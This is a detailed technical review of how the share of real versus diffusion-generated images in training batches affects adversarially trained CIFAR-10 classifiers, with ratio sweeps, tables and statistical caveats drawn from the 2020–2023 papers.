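# The ratio of real to diffusion-generated images in adversarial training batches

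## How real and generated images are mixed in a training batch

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes such changes to the training images so that the network learns to label them correctly anyway. This requires far more data than ordinary training. Since 2021, the strongest recipes for small-image datasets have supplied that data with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Generated images fill most of each training batch (the group of images used for a single update of the network), and real photographs make up the rest. The real share, α, is the fraction of the batch that is real, from 0 (all generated) to 1 (all real). On these datasets, most recipes set α between 0.2 and 0.4, even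 when the full training set has a thousand generated images for every real one.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, write the procedure as a min-max problem, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

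Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization finds the altered image $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the data.

The usual limit on the perturbation is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Some experiments instead cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation at 128/255, which allows larger changes in a few places.

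Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a randomly perturbed copy of the image. It then repeatedly finds the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, takes a small fixed step that way, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 for every image in every batch. Adversarial training therefore takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which is one reason the published experiments on the real share are few and coarse.

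Most of the recipes use a variant called TRADES, which splits the loss in two:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \cdot \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far the network's predicted probabilities shift under the worst perturbation, and the constant β (5 on the CIFAR datasets in the 2023 recipe) weights this term. The label $y$ appears only in the first term, so a generated image with a wrong label still provides a usable training signal through the second, because the network's prediction should stay stable around that image whatever it shows.

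Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the percentage it classifies correctly without one. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, so researchers have settled on a standard suite, AutoAttack (AA). It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

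The 2021 experiments use a similar attack suite, AA+MT, which runs the two adaptive PGD attacks and then a third that targets specific wrong classes. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports results under both suites for many of its networks. On CIFAR-10 the two figures agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. On CIFAR-100 the AA+MT figure is 0.4 to 0.8 points higher, which matters when comparing two settings that differ by only half a point.

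Nearly all the evidence on the share of real images comes from three datasets of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in 100 classes, so each class has only 500 for training. SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The models are wide residual networks in two sizes, WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters and WRN-70-16 with 267 million.

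Fifty thousand photographs are enough to train an ordinary classifier but too few to train a robust one. With real images alone, robust accuracy on the test set peaks early in training and then drops, while accuracy on the training set keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting and usually attribute it to a shortage of data, though the cause is still disputed.

### From one training set to two

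The first remedy was to add more photographs. In 2019 several groups used images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from outside the benchmark. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best network then available reached 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with such images and 57.14% without them. But most problems have no extra collection of images, and the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

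Generated images take the place of the outside photographs. The condition that makes the comparison fair is that the generator trains only on the classifier's own training set. For CIFAR-10 both the generator and the classifier start from the same 50,000 photographs, and no others enter at any point. The generated images can only re-express what the generator has extracted from photographs that the classifier already has. That is what makes their usefulness surprising, and it also explains why they might fail to replace the originals altogether. (TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset that turns up occasionally in this literature, is an exception in some experiments. There the generator trained on the full ImageNet collection, of which TinyImageNet is a subset.)

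A diffusion model is trained on real images with varying amounts of random noise added, and it learns to predict the original images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. The 2021 recipes use the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which Ho and colleagues published in 2020. The 2023 recipe uses EDM, a 2022 design by Karras and colleagues that needs only about 20 denoising steps per image and produces images closer to the real ones.

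"Closer" here refers to the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart a large set of generated images and a set of real ones are in the features computed by Inception, an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues quote an FID of 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM when neither model is told which class to draw, and they measure 1.82 for the version of EDM that is told the class. A person cannot tell DDPM images from EDM images by eye.

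Gowal and colleagues set out the procedure that later recipes follow. They first train the generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the training set. They then draw a large pool of images from the generator, label each one, and train the robust classifier on the original set and the pool together. They draw the pool once, in advance, because generating fresh images during training would slow every step. The pool is therefore finite, and its images recur during training, though less often than the real images.

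The original photographs come with human labels, but how generated images are labelled depends on the generator. The DDPM in the 2021 recipes is unconditional, so its images come without labels. The ordinary classifier therefore gives each image a pseudo-label, the class it predicts is most likely. Gowal and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 with test accuracy of 95.68% on CIFAR-10, 96.54% on SVHN and 79.98% on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, they sampled until they had 100,000 images in each class, or one million in total. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and the lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests that errors are much more common there.

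The class-conditional EDM in the 2023 recipe removes this step, because the class requested from the model serves as the image's label. Wang and colleagues still use an ordinary classifier to filter some of the generated images. For their one-million-image CIFAR pools, they generated five million images, scored each with the classifier, and kept the top 20% in every class. For larger pools, and for SVHN, they kept every image. A five-million-image CIFAR pool is therefore less selective as well as larger, so comparing it with a one-million-image pool does not isolate the effect of size.

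What remains is to combine the two sources. Gowal and colleagues write the objective as a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

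The first expectation is over the original training set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ with its true labels. The second is over the generator's distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$, with labels from the non-robust classifier $f_{\text{NR}}$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations. At α = 1 the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary adversarial training. At α = 0 the network trains only on generated images, although the generator itself was trained on the real ones.

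In code, α sets the fraction of each batch drawn from the training set. With a batch of 1,024 and α = 0.3, the program draws about 307 images from the training set and 717 from the pool, perturbs them all, and averages the loss. This average estimates the weighted sum above, so explicit weights are unnecessary.

### Reading the "ratio"

The papers call α the "original-to-generated ratio", but it is the fraction of images that are real. Rebuffi and colleagues define a ratio of 0.3 as 3 real images for every 7 generated, a real share of 30%, and Wang and colleagues adopt the same definition. An ordinary ratio of 0.3 would mean 3 real images for every 10 generated, a real share of 23%. Both teams describe a ratio of 1 as training on the original set alone, which confirms the definition, since an ordinary ratio of 1 would mean equal numbers of real and generated images.

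Training code may specify the generated fraction of a batch instead of the real fraction. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) released training scripts for *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, adapted from an implementation of the 2021 recipe. Their example command for a million DDPM images sets the option "unsup-fraction" to 0.7. The accompanying notes do not define this option, but it is probably the generated share, because "unsup" presumably stands for "unsupervised" (images without human labels) and the 2021 recipe uses a real share of 0.3. If so, copying 0.3 from a paper into that option would result in training on 70% real images.

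### A fixed budget of images

Wang and colleagues fix the length of an epoch at the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10 an epoch is always 50,000 images, whether the pool holds a million images or fifty million, and at α = 0.3 it consists of 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. If an epoch were one pass through all the training data, as it normally is, adding a million generated images would make it 21 times as long, and any improvement could come from the extra computation. The 2021 papers also keep epoch length fixed, by counting in "CIFAR-10-equivalent epochs".

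The training budget is fixed, so every photograph added to a batch displaces a generated image. A larger pool of generated images does not lengthen training, and generating it takes comparatively little time. Wang and colleagues needed about 11 hours on four GPUs to generate five million images, while training the larger network took nearly ten minutes per epoch on eight GPUs, or about two weeks for 2,000 epochs.

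Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of each batch is real, and training runs for $E$ epochs of $N$ images each, using $N$ photographs and a pool of $M$ generated images. Over the whole run, each photograph appears $\alpha E$ times on average, and each generated image appears $(1-\alpha)EN/M$ times. With 50,000 photographs, $\alpha = 0.3$, one million generated images and 400 epochs, each photograph appears 120 times on average and each generated image 14 times. With the same number of photographs, $\alpha = 0.2$, 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, the averages are 400 and 1.6.

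These two settings come from the 2023 recipe. The table adds one from 2021 and another from 2023. Its last column gives the share of real images that would result if all real and generated images were pooled and each had an equal chance of selection.

| CIFAR-10 recipe | Generated images | Epochs | Real share (α) | Appearances per real image | Appearances per generated image | Real share under even pooling |
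|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, DDPM | 1 million | 800 | 0.3 | 240 | 28 | 4.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, EDM | 1 million | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 14 | 4.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, EDM | 20 million | 2,400 | 0.2 | 480 | 4.8 | 0.25% |
| Wang and colleagues, EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 1.6 | 0.1% |

(The counts for real images are approximate to about 2%, because both teams hold back 1,024 training photographs for validation.)

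Even pooling, which combines the real and generated images and shuffles them, is the natural baseline. With fifty million generated images, a batch of 1,024 would then contain one photograph on average. At a real share of α = 0.2, it contains about 205, or 200 times as many.

The weight on a single photograph, relative to a single generated image, is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{M}{N}.$$

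The weight of each photograph relative to each generated image is 8.6 for α = 0.3 and a million generated images, and 250 for α = 0.2 and fifty million. So when Wang and colleagues lower the share of photographs from 0.3 to 0.2 for their larger pools, based on their tests on CIFAR-10, each photograph gains relative weight, because the pool has grown much faster than the share has shrunk. The lower setting therefore means "less real data" in terms of share, but not in terms of per-image weight. The share determines how much of the gradient comes from photographs as a group, while the per-image weight determines how often the network trains on the same photographs, and so how much opportunity it has to memorise them.

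Experiments by Wang and colleagues in 2023 allow a rough comparison of how repeating real photographs affects robust overfitting with and without generated images. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 photographs alone for 400 epochs, so each photograph appeared 400 times. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.57% at the best checkpoint to 44.89% at the last, which shows robust overfitting. They also trained the same network for 2,000 epochs with 20 million generated images at α = 0.2, or four generated images for every real one. Each photograph again appeared 400 times, but accuracy was 67.22% at the best checkpoint and 67.17% at the last. The second run took five times as many updates, so the two are not matched in every respect, but repeating the photographs 400 times was evidently not enough to cause the collapse at this mixing ratio.

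## Ratio sweeps on CIFAR-10 with the generators of 2021

Researchers began reserving part of each batch for the original photographs before they trained on generated images, when the added data were outside photographs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added half a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. That collection was a natural source because CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it, but most of its images fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. They therefore trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for everything else, and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images per class, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 then supplied the pseudo-labels.

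Their algorithm multiplies the loss on each pseudo-labelled image by a weight $w$. They give two reasons for setting $w$ below 1: the labelled images may be more relevant to the task, and their labels are usually more accurate. In practice they set the weighting through the batch, which held 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 pseudo-labelled images from outside the dataset. Because there were ten times as many outside images as CIFAR-10 images, this even split amounts to $w = 0.1$. The real share is 0.5 if "real" means only CIFAR-10's own images, since the outside images are photographs too.

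The resulting network classified 62.5% of test images correctly under the strongest attack Carmon and colleagues tried, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier network trained with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, which came out a year later, its accuracy is 59.53%. The extra images in SVHN come with true labels, so they could also measure how much the pseudo-labels reduced accuracy. Replacing them with the true labels raised robust accuracy only from 86.0% to 86.4%, under a perturbation limit half the usual size. On SVHN at least, wrong labels were therefore little reason to limit the use of extra images.

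### Where 0.3 came from

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested the even split by varying the share of CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,024. They used the same half-million outside images and trained a WRN-28-10 with the original adversarial loss (not TRADES). The best mix was 3 CIFAR-10 images to 7 outside ones. Its accuracy was 0.95 points higher than that of the even split, which reached 58.41% ± 0.25 over ten runs. As the share of CIFAR-10 images grew, accuracy fell gradually to about 50.8%, the same as for networks trained without any outside images.

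They took this to mean that the outside images were well aligned with CIFAR-10, so the network benefited from seeing them more often. Moving from 1:1 to 3:7 reduced the weight of each CIFAR-10 photograph from 10 times that of an outside image to 4.3 times. Pooling all the images evenly would make the weights equal and bring CIFAR-10's share of each batch to about 9%, so the best setting still heavily favoured the originals.

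In the same paper, Gowal and his co-authors repeated the selection from 80 Million Tiny Images with a different classifier and got a somewhat different half-million images. With the split still even, the new set raised robust accuracy by 0.71 points, to 59.12%. A smaller selection of 200,000 images gave 57.29%, and a larger one of a million gave 58.89%, presumably because the later picks fit the ten classes less well. The choice of extra images therefore mattered about as much as the share, which had accounted for 0.95 points, and a share tuned on one set may not be the best for another. They nonetheless adopted 3:7 for their final recipe, which also switched to TRADES, a WRN-70-16, and weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights instead of the last ones. Their best network also used their own selection of images, not the set on which they had tuned the share.

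The March 2021 preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues, from the same company and with Gowal as joint first author, also sets the share of original CIFAR-10 images to 0.3 by default, for "additional generated or external data" alike. This value was very probably carried over from the sweep on photographs a few months earlier, since the two papers share authors and the preprint uses one default for both kinds of data. But the preprint also tunes the share separately for each generator. At a share of 0.3, each CIFAR-10 photograph counted for 8.6 times as much as an added image, twice the figure in the 2020 recipe, because the pool held a million generated images instead of half a million outside ones.

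The preprint later became two conference papers. The one on generated data, by Gowal and colleagues (2021), reports the preprint's sweep again and adds one more generator. Matching accuracies in the preprint and this paper come from the same experiment, so they do not count as replication.

### A million blurry images

Before turning to better generators, Gowal and colleagues tried a very crude one that produces varied but unrealistic images. It was a hard test of their hypothesis that extra images must be diverse and must add to the training set without duplicating it. Common augmentations, such as blending two photographs, had done little for robust accuracy in earlier work, and the team suspected that the altered copies stay too close to the originals.

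The generator is a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). For each class, the procedure uses principal component analysis to find the 200 directions in which the 5,000 training images vary most. It describes each image by its position along those directions, then fits a Gaussian using the mean and covariance of the 5,000 positions. To make a new image, it draws a random point from this Gaussian, converts the point back to pixels, and clips the values to the permitted range. The generated images capture little beyond the average look of a class and which pixels tend to brighten or darken together. They are extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62, compared with 3.15 for the DDPM images.

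The team generated 100,000 images per class, a million in total, and trained WRN-28-10 networks with the share of real images ranging from 100% to 0%. Every share between 50% and 90% beat real images alone. A share of 80% worked best, raising robust accuracy by 0.93 points, from 54.44% to 55.37%. Below 50%, the blurry generated images made results worse than training on real images alone. The paper calls the gain comparable to that from TRADES or weight averaging, which added 1.11 and 1.41 points respectively in the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 alone.

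At a share of 80%, each photograph carries 80 times the weight of one Gaussian image, so the blurry images act as a small admixture. The team attributes the benefit to the variety of the images and gives sufficient conditions under which even unrealistic ones can help a large enough network. More simply, strange images with roughly right labels might just regularise the network, making it harder to memorise the photographs, without adding any information about the classes. The sweep does not separate these explanations. If the gain is genuine, the sweep does establish that the best share of originals depends strongly on the added images: it is 30% when they are well-chosen photographs and 80% when they are blurry.

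### Four trained generators

The main sweep repeats the procedure with four generators:

- BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks. Such a model learns by competing against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.
- VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a compact code and to rebuild them, and then generates new images from random codes.
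- DDPM is the diffusion model.

The team trained its own BigGAN and used published versions of the other three generators. Each supplied a million images, 100,000 per class. For BigGAN and VDVAE, the team generated five million images and kept those that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

The table gives the accuracy of a WRN-28-10 under AA+MT at the best real share found for each generator. Real images alone give 54.44%.

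| Source of the million images | FID of the pool | Robust accuracy at the best share | Gain over real images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian per class | 117.62 | 55.37% | +0.93 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | +1.07 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | +1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | +3.73 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | +6.29 |

All five sources help when mixed at the right share, and Gowal and colleagues report that this share differs by source. They describe a trade-off in which a higher real share brings the training images closer to the true distribution but leaves less in the batch that is not already in the training set. A fairly safe inference from the two papers is that 0.3 was the best share tested for DDPM, or tied for best. The preprint's headline WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images scores 60.73%, which equals the best value in the sweep, and the preprint's default for such networks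 is 0.3.

FID only roughly predicts the order of the gains. It separates the three weak sources from the two strong ones, but StyleGAN2 is 2.56 points behind DDPM despite having the better FID. The team cites nearest-neighbour measurements suggesting that StyleGAN2 slightly memorised the training set.

The generators also differ in their effect late in training. Rebuffi and colleagues tracked robust accuracy during training without weight averaging, using images from BigGAN, VDVAE and DDPM, each at its tuned share. Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting. With the other two, robust test accuracy still fell after the learning rate dropped, so adding a million new images is not enough by itself to stop the decline.

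### Generated images alone, real images alone, and both

In a separate set of runs, a WRN-28-10 trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% on the real test set, 4 points more than the 54.44% it reached when trained only on real images. Trained only on BigGAN images, the same network reached 43.34%.

With DDPM, mixing real and generated images reaches 60.73%, better than using either alone. Adding generated images to real ones gains 6.29 points, and adding real images to generated ones gains 2.3. The second gain is harder to explain, because the generator was already trained on all of those real images. With BigGAN, the real images contribute more to the mixture. Adding them to generated images gains more than 12 points, while adding generated images to real ones gains 1.55.

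The team says a million DDPM images can beat 50,000 photographs because the generator supplies many more varied, high-quality images than the original set contains. That is plausible, but the size of the advantage depends on how one trains on the photographs. The 54.44% figure comes from networks trained with only the standard augmentation, which shifts each image by a few pixels. The preprint also tested CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another. With CutMix and weight averaging, photographs alone gave 57.50%, give or take 0.24 over ten runs.

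DDPM images alone beat that stronger baseline by less than a point, and the DDPM mixture beat it by 3.2 points. The best mixtures with BigGAN, VDVAE and Gaussian images fell behind it, so on this network CutMix, a simple cut-and-paste augmentation, helped more than a million images from any of those three sources. Adding CutMix to the DDPM mixture left robust accuracy at 60.73% on the WRN-28-10 but raised it from 63.58% to 64.20% on the WRN-70-16.

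Outside photographs remained better than any of these million-image sets. With half a million of them at the same default share, the preprint's WRN-28-10 reached 63.05%, 2.3 points above the DDPM mixture, which used twice as many added images. Gowal and colleagues needed far more generated images to close that gap, bringing the same network to 63.38% with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs of training.

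### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but the sweep shows no trade-off between this clean accuracy and robustness when generated images are added. It also shows no consistent link between the two measures. Gowal and colleagues report that clean accuracy rose by up to 1.27 points with BigGAN images, 3.45 with StyleGAN2 and 2.05 with DDPM. VDVAE images did not improve clean accuracy, although they raised robust accuracy by a point. StyleGAN2 images gave higher clean accuracy than DDPM images but much lower robust accuracy.

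The mix of real and generated images that gives the highest robust accuracy may not give the highest clean accuracy. In the preprint, the most robust DDPM network has a clean accuracy of 85.97%, which is 1.65 points above the 84.32% for real images alone. The largest gain in clean accuracy in the DDPM sweep was 2.05 points, so another mix apparently gave higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. However, the difference is only 0.4 points, and clean accuracy is noisy in these experiments. Ten networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone in 2020 had a clean accuracy of 84.85 ± 1.20%. Those networks may have varied more because they did not use weight averaging, but chance could easily explain a gain the size of BigGAN's, though not one the size of StyleGAN2's. For comparison, the half-million outside photographs raised clean accuracy by 5 points.

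### How much the sweeps can resolve

For the 2021 sweeps, the team trained only two networks per setting. During training they measured robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images with a 40-step PGD attack, and they kept the checkpoint of each network that scored highest. They then picked the better of the two networks on the same 1,024 images and ran the full attack on it with the 10,000 test images, so each point on the published curves is the result for a single network.

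The validation set is small for this job. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error on 1,024 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1024}} \approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The comparison between two networks is somewhat better than this suggests, because both face the same images and what is hard for one is mostly hard for the other. If they disagreed on one image in ten, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point. On the test set it would be 0.3. The preprint tunes the share on the validation images, so it could easily miss the best share when its rivals are half a point away.

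Chance in training adds to this. Ten WRN-28-10 networks trained on real images alone had a robust accuracy of 54.44%, with a spread of 0.39. If that is a standard deviation, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so a gap of less than about one point between two settings means little. The team measured this spread only for real images. The 2020 runs suggest that it changes little when a second source enters the batch, since their spread was 0.23 without outside photographs and 0.25 with them. The 2021 paper also gives the average absolute difference between the paired networks as "-0.12%", but an absolute difference cannot be negative. Independent runs with a spread of 0.39 would differ by 0.44 points on average.

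Picking the highest point on a curve inflates the apparent gain further. If ten shares were all equally good, the best would still score about 0.6 points above their common level by chance, which is a large part of the 0.93 points claimed for the Gaussian images. But the shares from 50% to 90% all beat the ten-run average, which is evidence of a real effect because chance would seldom produce such a run. It is much less certain that the peak is at 80%.

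According to Rebuffi and colleagues, the networks without added data trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512, with a learning rate that drops sharply two-thirds of the way through. The networks trained on mixtures ran for 800 epochs in batches of 1,024, with a learning rate that declines smoothly. Going from real images alone to a mixture therefore changed more than the ratio of real to generated images. The separate schedules probably favoured the baseline, if anything. In the 2020 experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone did 3.3 points worse with the smooth schedule, and doubling their training from 200 to 400 epochs did not help. Still, a gain of a single point over this baseline cannot be attributed to the added images alone.

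The two papers also describe the DDPM pool differently. According to the preprint, the team drew five million images from every generator and kept the 20% that the classifier scored highest. The later paper restricts this filtering to BigGAN and VDVAE. The FID of the DDPM pool differs accordingly, 6.84 in the preprint and 3.15 in the later paper, yet both report the same 60.73% robust and 85.97% clean accuracy. The later paper also gives 400 epochs for the mixtures, while the preprint gives 800. It is hard to see how both descriptions can fit the same network, so anyone reproducing the result has to choose between them.

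The large differences hold despite these caveats. DDPM images help 2.56 points more than StyleGAN2 images, which help 2.18 points more than BigGAN images. DDPM images alone beat photographs alone under standard augmentation by 4 points. Adding photographs to DDPM images gains another 2.3 points, about four standard deviations of the difference between two runs, which is good evidence for keeping some real images in the batch. BigGAN images probably also improve on real images alone, though the change of schedule makes this less certain.

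The ranking of BigGAN, VDVAE and the Gaussian images is not reliable, because only 0.62 points separate the best of them from the worst. The exact value of the default is also uncertain. The 2020 sweep gives fair evidence that 0.3 beats 0.5 when the added images are photographs from outside the dataset, and the 2021 sweep shows that a share near 0.3 works well with DDPM images. Neither sweep was precise enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.2 or 0.4 if the true difference is half a point.

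## Ratio sweeps on CIFAR-10 with EDM images

In 2023, Wang and colleagues replaced the DDPM images with EDM images, kept most of the 2021 recipe, and examined the real share again. They tested different shares on CIFAR-10 with pools of one million and five million generated images. Based on the results, they chose a real share of 0.3 for one million generated images and 0.2 for any larger pool, on both CIFAR datasets.

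### One million images

The million-image sweep used WRN-28-10 networks with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and varied the share of real images in each batch from 0 to 1. Clean and robust accuracy both peaked at a share of 0.3. Training on generated images alone gave better results than training on real images alone, as it had with DDPM images.

The paper shows this sweep only as a graph, but two of its points probably appear as numbers elsewhere in the paper, if the sweep used the team's default of 400 epochs and batches of 512. At a share of 0.3, clean accuracy is 91.12% and AutoAttack accuracy is 63.35%, compared with 84.55% and 54.37% with real images alone. Adding EDM images at this share therefore raises robust accuracy by 9 points and clean accuracy by 6.6, while the 2021 DDPM mixture raised them by 6.3 and 1.65.

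The position of the peak is less certain than its height above the two ends. Wang and colleagues trained the network at 0.3 five times and got a robust accuracy of 63.35 ± 0.12%, and a clean accuracy of 91.12 ± 0.15%. They could not afford to repeat their other experiments. If 0.12 is a standard deviation, as the paper implies, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$0.12 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.17$$

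percentage points. Two settings would have to differ by about 0.35 points before one run of each could separate them with any confidence. The spread itself is also uncertain, because five runs are few: the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.34.

### Five million images

With five million images, the team compared only two shares, 0.2 and 0.3, at three training lengths. The table gives every result, including accuracy under PGD-40, a 40-step attack weaker than AutoAttack.

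| Batch size | Epochs | Real share (α) | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 400 | 0.2 | 91.15% | 64.97% | 64.25% |
| 512 | 400 | 0.3 | 91.07% | 64.88% | 64.05% |
| 1,024 | 800 | 0.2 | 91.87% | 66.43% | 65.53% |
| 1,024 | 800 | 0.3 | 91.72% | 66.43% | 65.40% |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 0.2 | 92.16% | 67.47% | 66.34% |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 0.3 | 91.88% | 67.19% | 66.29% |

A share of 0.2 does better in eight of the nine comparisons and ties in the other, and Wang and colleagues describe it as "consistently" better. But the nine comparisons are not independent, since each network supplies three of them. The AutoAttack gaps are 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 points, or 20, 13 and 5 of the 10,000 test images. Even the largest gap is little more than one standard deviation of the difference between two runs. If the two shares were equally good, a gap that large would occur about one time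 in four.

Across the three pairs, 0.2 has an average advantage of 0.13 points, with a standard error of about 0.10. If the two ratios worked equally well, an average at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in five. The true difference is probably less than a third of a point in either direction. These estimates assume that the spread measured with a million images also applies to five million and to longer training, which nobody has checked. The data slightly favour 0.2, but they more strongly support the conclusion that the choice between 0.2 and 0.3 hardly matters.

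Other settings in the recipe matter more than the share. With a million images and the share fixed at 0.3, the result rose by 0.52 points with label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty in each label. Lowering β, the weight on the stability term in TRADES, from 5 to 2 reduced the result by 1.03 points. The paper also has an unexplained difference larger than the effect of the share. Its batch-size table gives 65.21% for five million images and batches of 512, about a point above both results for that batch size in the comparison of shares. The networks in the batch-size table may have trained for 800 epochs instead of the stated 400, which would make the table's 65.29% for batches of 1,024 fairly consistent with the 65.40% and 65.53% above.

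The comparison also stops at 0.2, the lower of the two values tested. If 0.2 really is better than 0.3, then 0.1 might be better still. One reason to wonder is that with five million generated images and a share of 0.2, each photograph carries 25 times the weight of a generated image, compared with 8.6 times with a million images and a share of 0.3. Keeping the weight at 8.6 with five million images would require a share of about 0.08, well below anything the team tried.

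### Did the larger pool cause the change?

Batch size and training length are equal within each pair, so they do not explain the preference for 0.2. They differ between pairs, and their effect is much larger than that of the share. At 0.2, robust accuracy rises by 2.09 points from the shortest runs to the longest. Batch size and epochs double together, so all six networks make about 40,000 updates, but the longer runs average each update over more images.

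However, the two pools differ in selection as well as size. The million images are the classifier's top-scoring 20%, while the five-million pool is unfiltered. Either difference could have changed the best share.

A larger pool of generated images should favour a lower real share, because each generated image is repeated less often. Over 400 epochs at a real share of 0.3, each generated image appears 14 times on average with a pool of one million and 2.8 times with a pool of five million.

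Removing the selection could raise or lower the best share of photographs. A classifier gives low scores to malformed images and to images that do not match their labels. Restoring these makes the average generated image worse, which favours more photographs. But the classifier also gives low scores to good images that are hard to classify, such as a cat that looks like a dog. Such images are scarce in a filtered pool, so the photographs have to supply them. An unfiltered pool contains more of them, which would reduce the need for photographs. There is some evidence that filtering moves a pool away from the real distribution. The DDPM pool has a worse FID in the 2021 preprint, which describes it as filtered, than in the later paper, which does not.

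Sweeping the share on both the full pool of five million images and a random million drawn from it would separate the effect of pool size from that of filtering. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) does part of this experiment. It trains networks with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within the limit changes the label, and it samples its million images at random to avoid bias from the classifier. But it keeps the share at 30% for pools of one, five and ten million, so its results don't show whether the best share changes with pool size. The filtered million is still in use, for example in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), which takes its generated images from the set that Wang and colleagues released.

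The evidence does not show whether the larger pool, selection, or chance caused the move from 0.3 to 0.2. Wang and colleagues still used 0.2 for their 20-million and 50-million pools, for CIFAR-100, and for the WRN-70-16. Their published comparisons of shares cover only CIFAR-10, the WRN-28-10, and pools of one and five million images.

### Varying the pool at a fixed share

In a separate experiment, the team kept the share of real images at 0.3 and varied the number of generated images from 50,000 to 50 million. Each run used a WRN-28-10, batches of 512 and 400 epochs, so each real image appeared about 120 times regardless of the number of generated images. The second and third columns follow from these settings. The last two give AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

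| Generated images | Appearances per generated image | Weight of a photograph relative to a generated image | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 0.43 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 0.86 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 1.7 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 4.3 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 8.6 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
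| 5 million | 2.8 | 43 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
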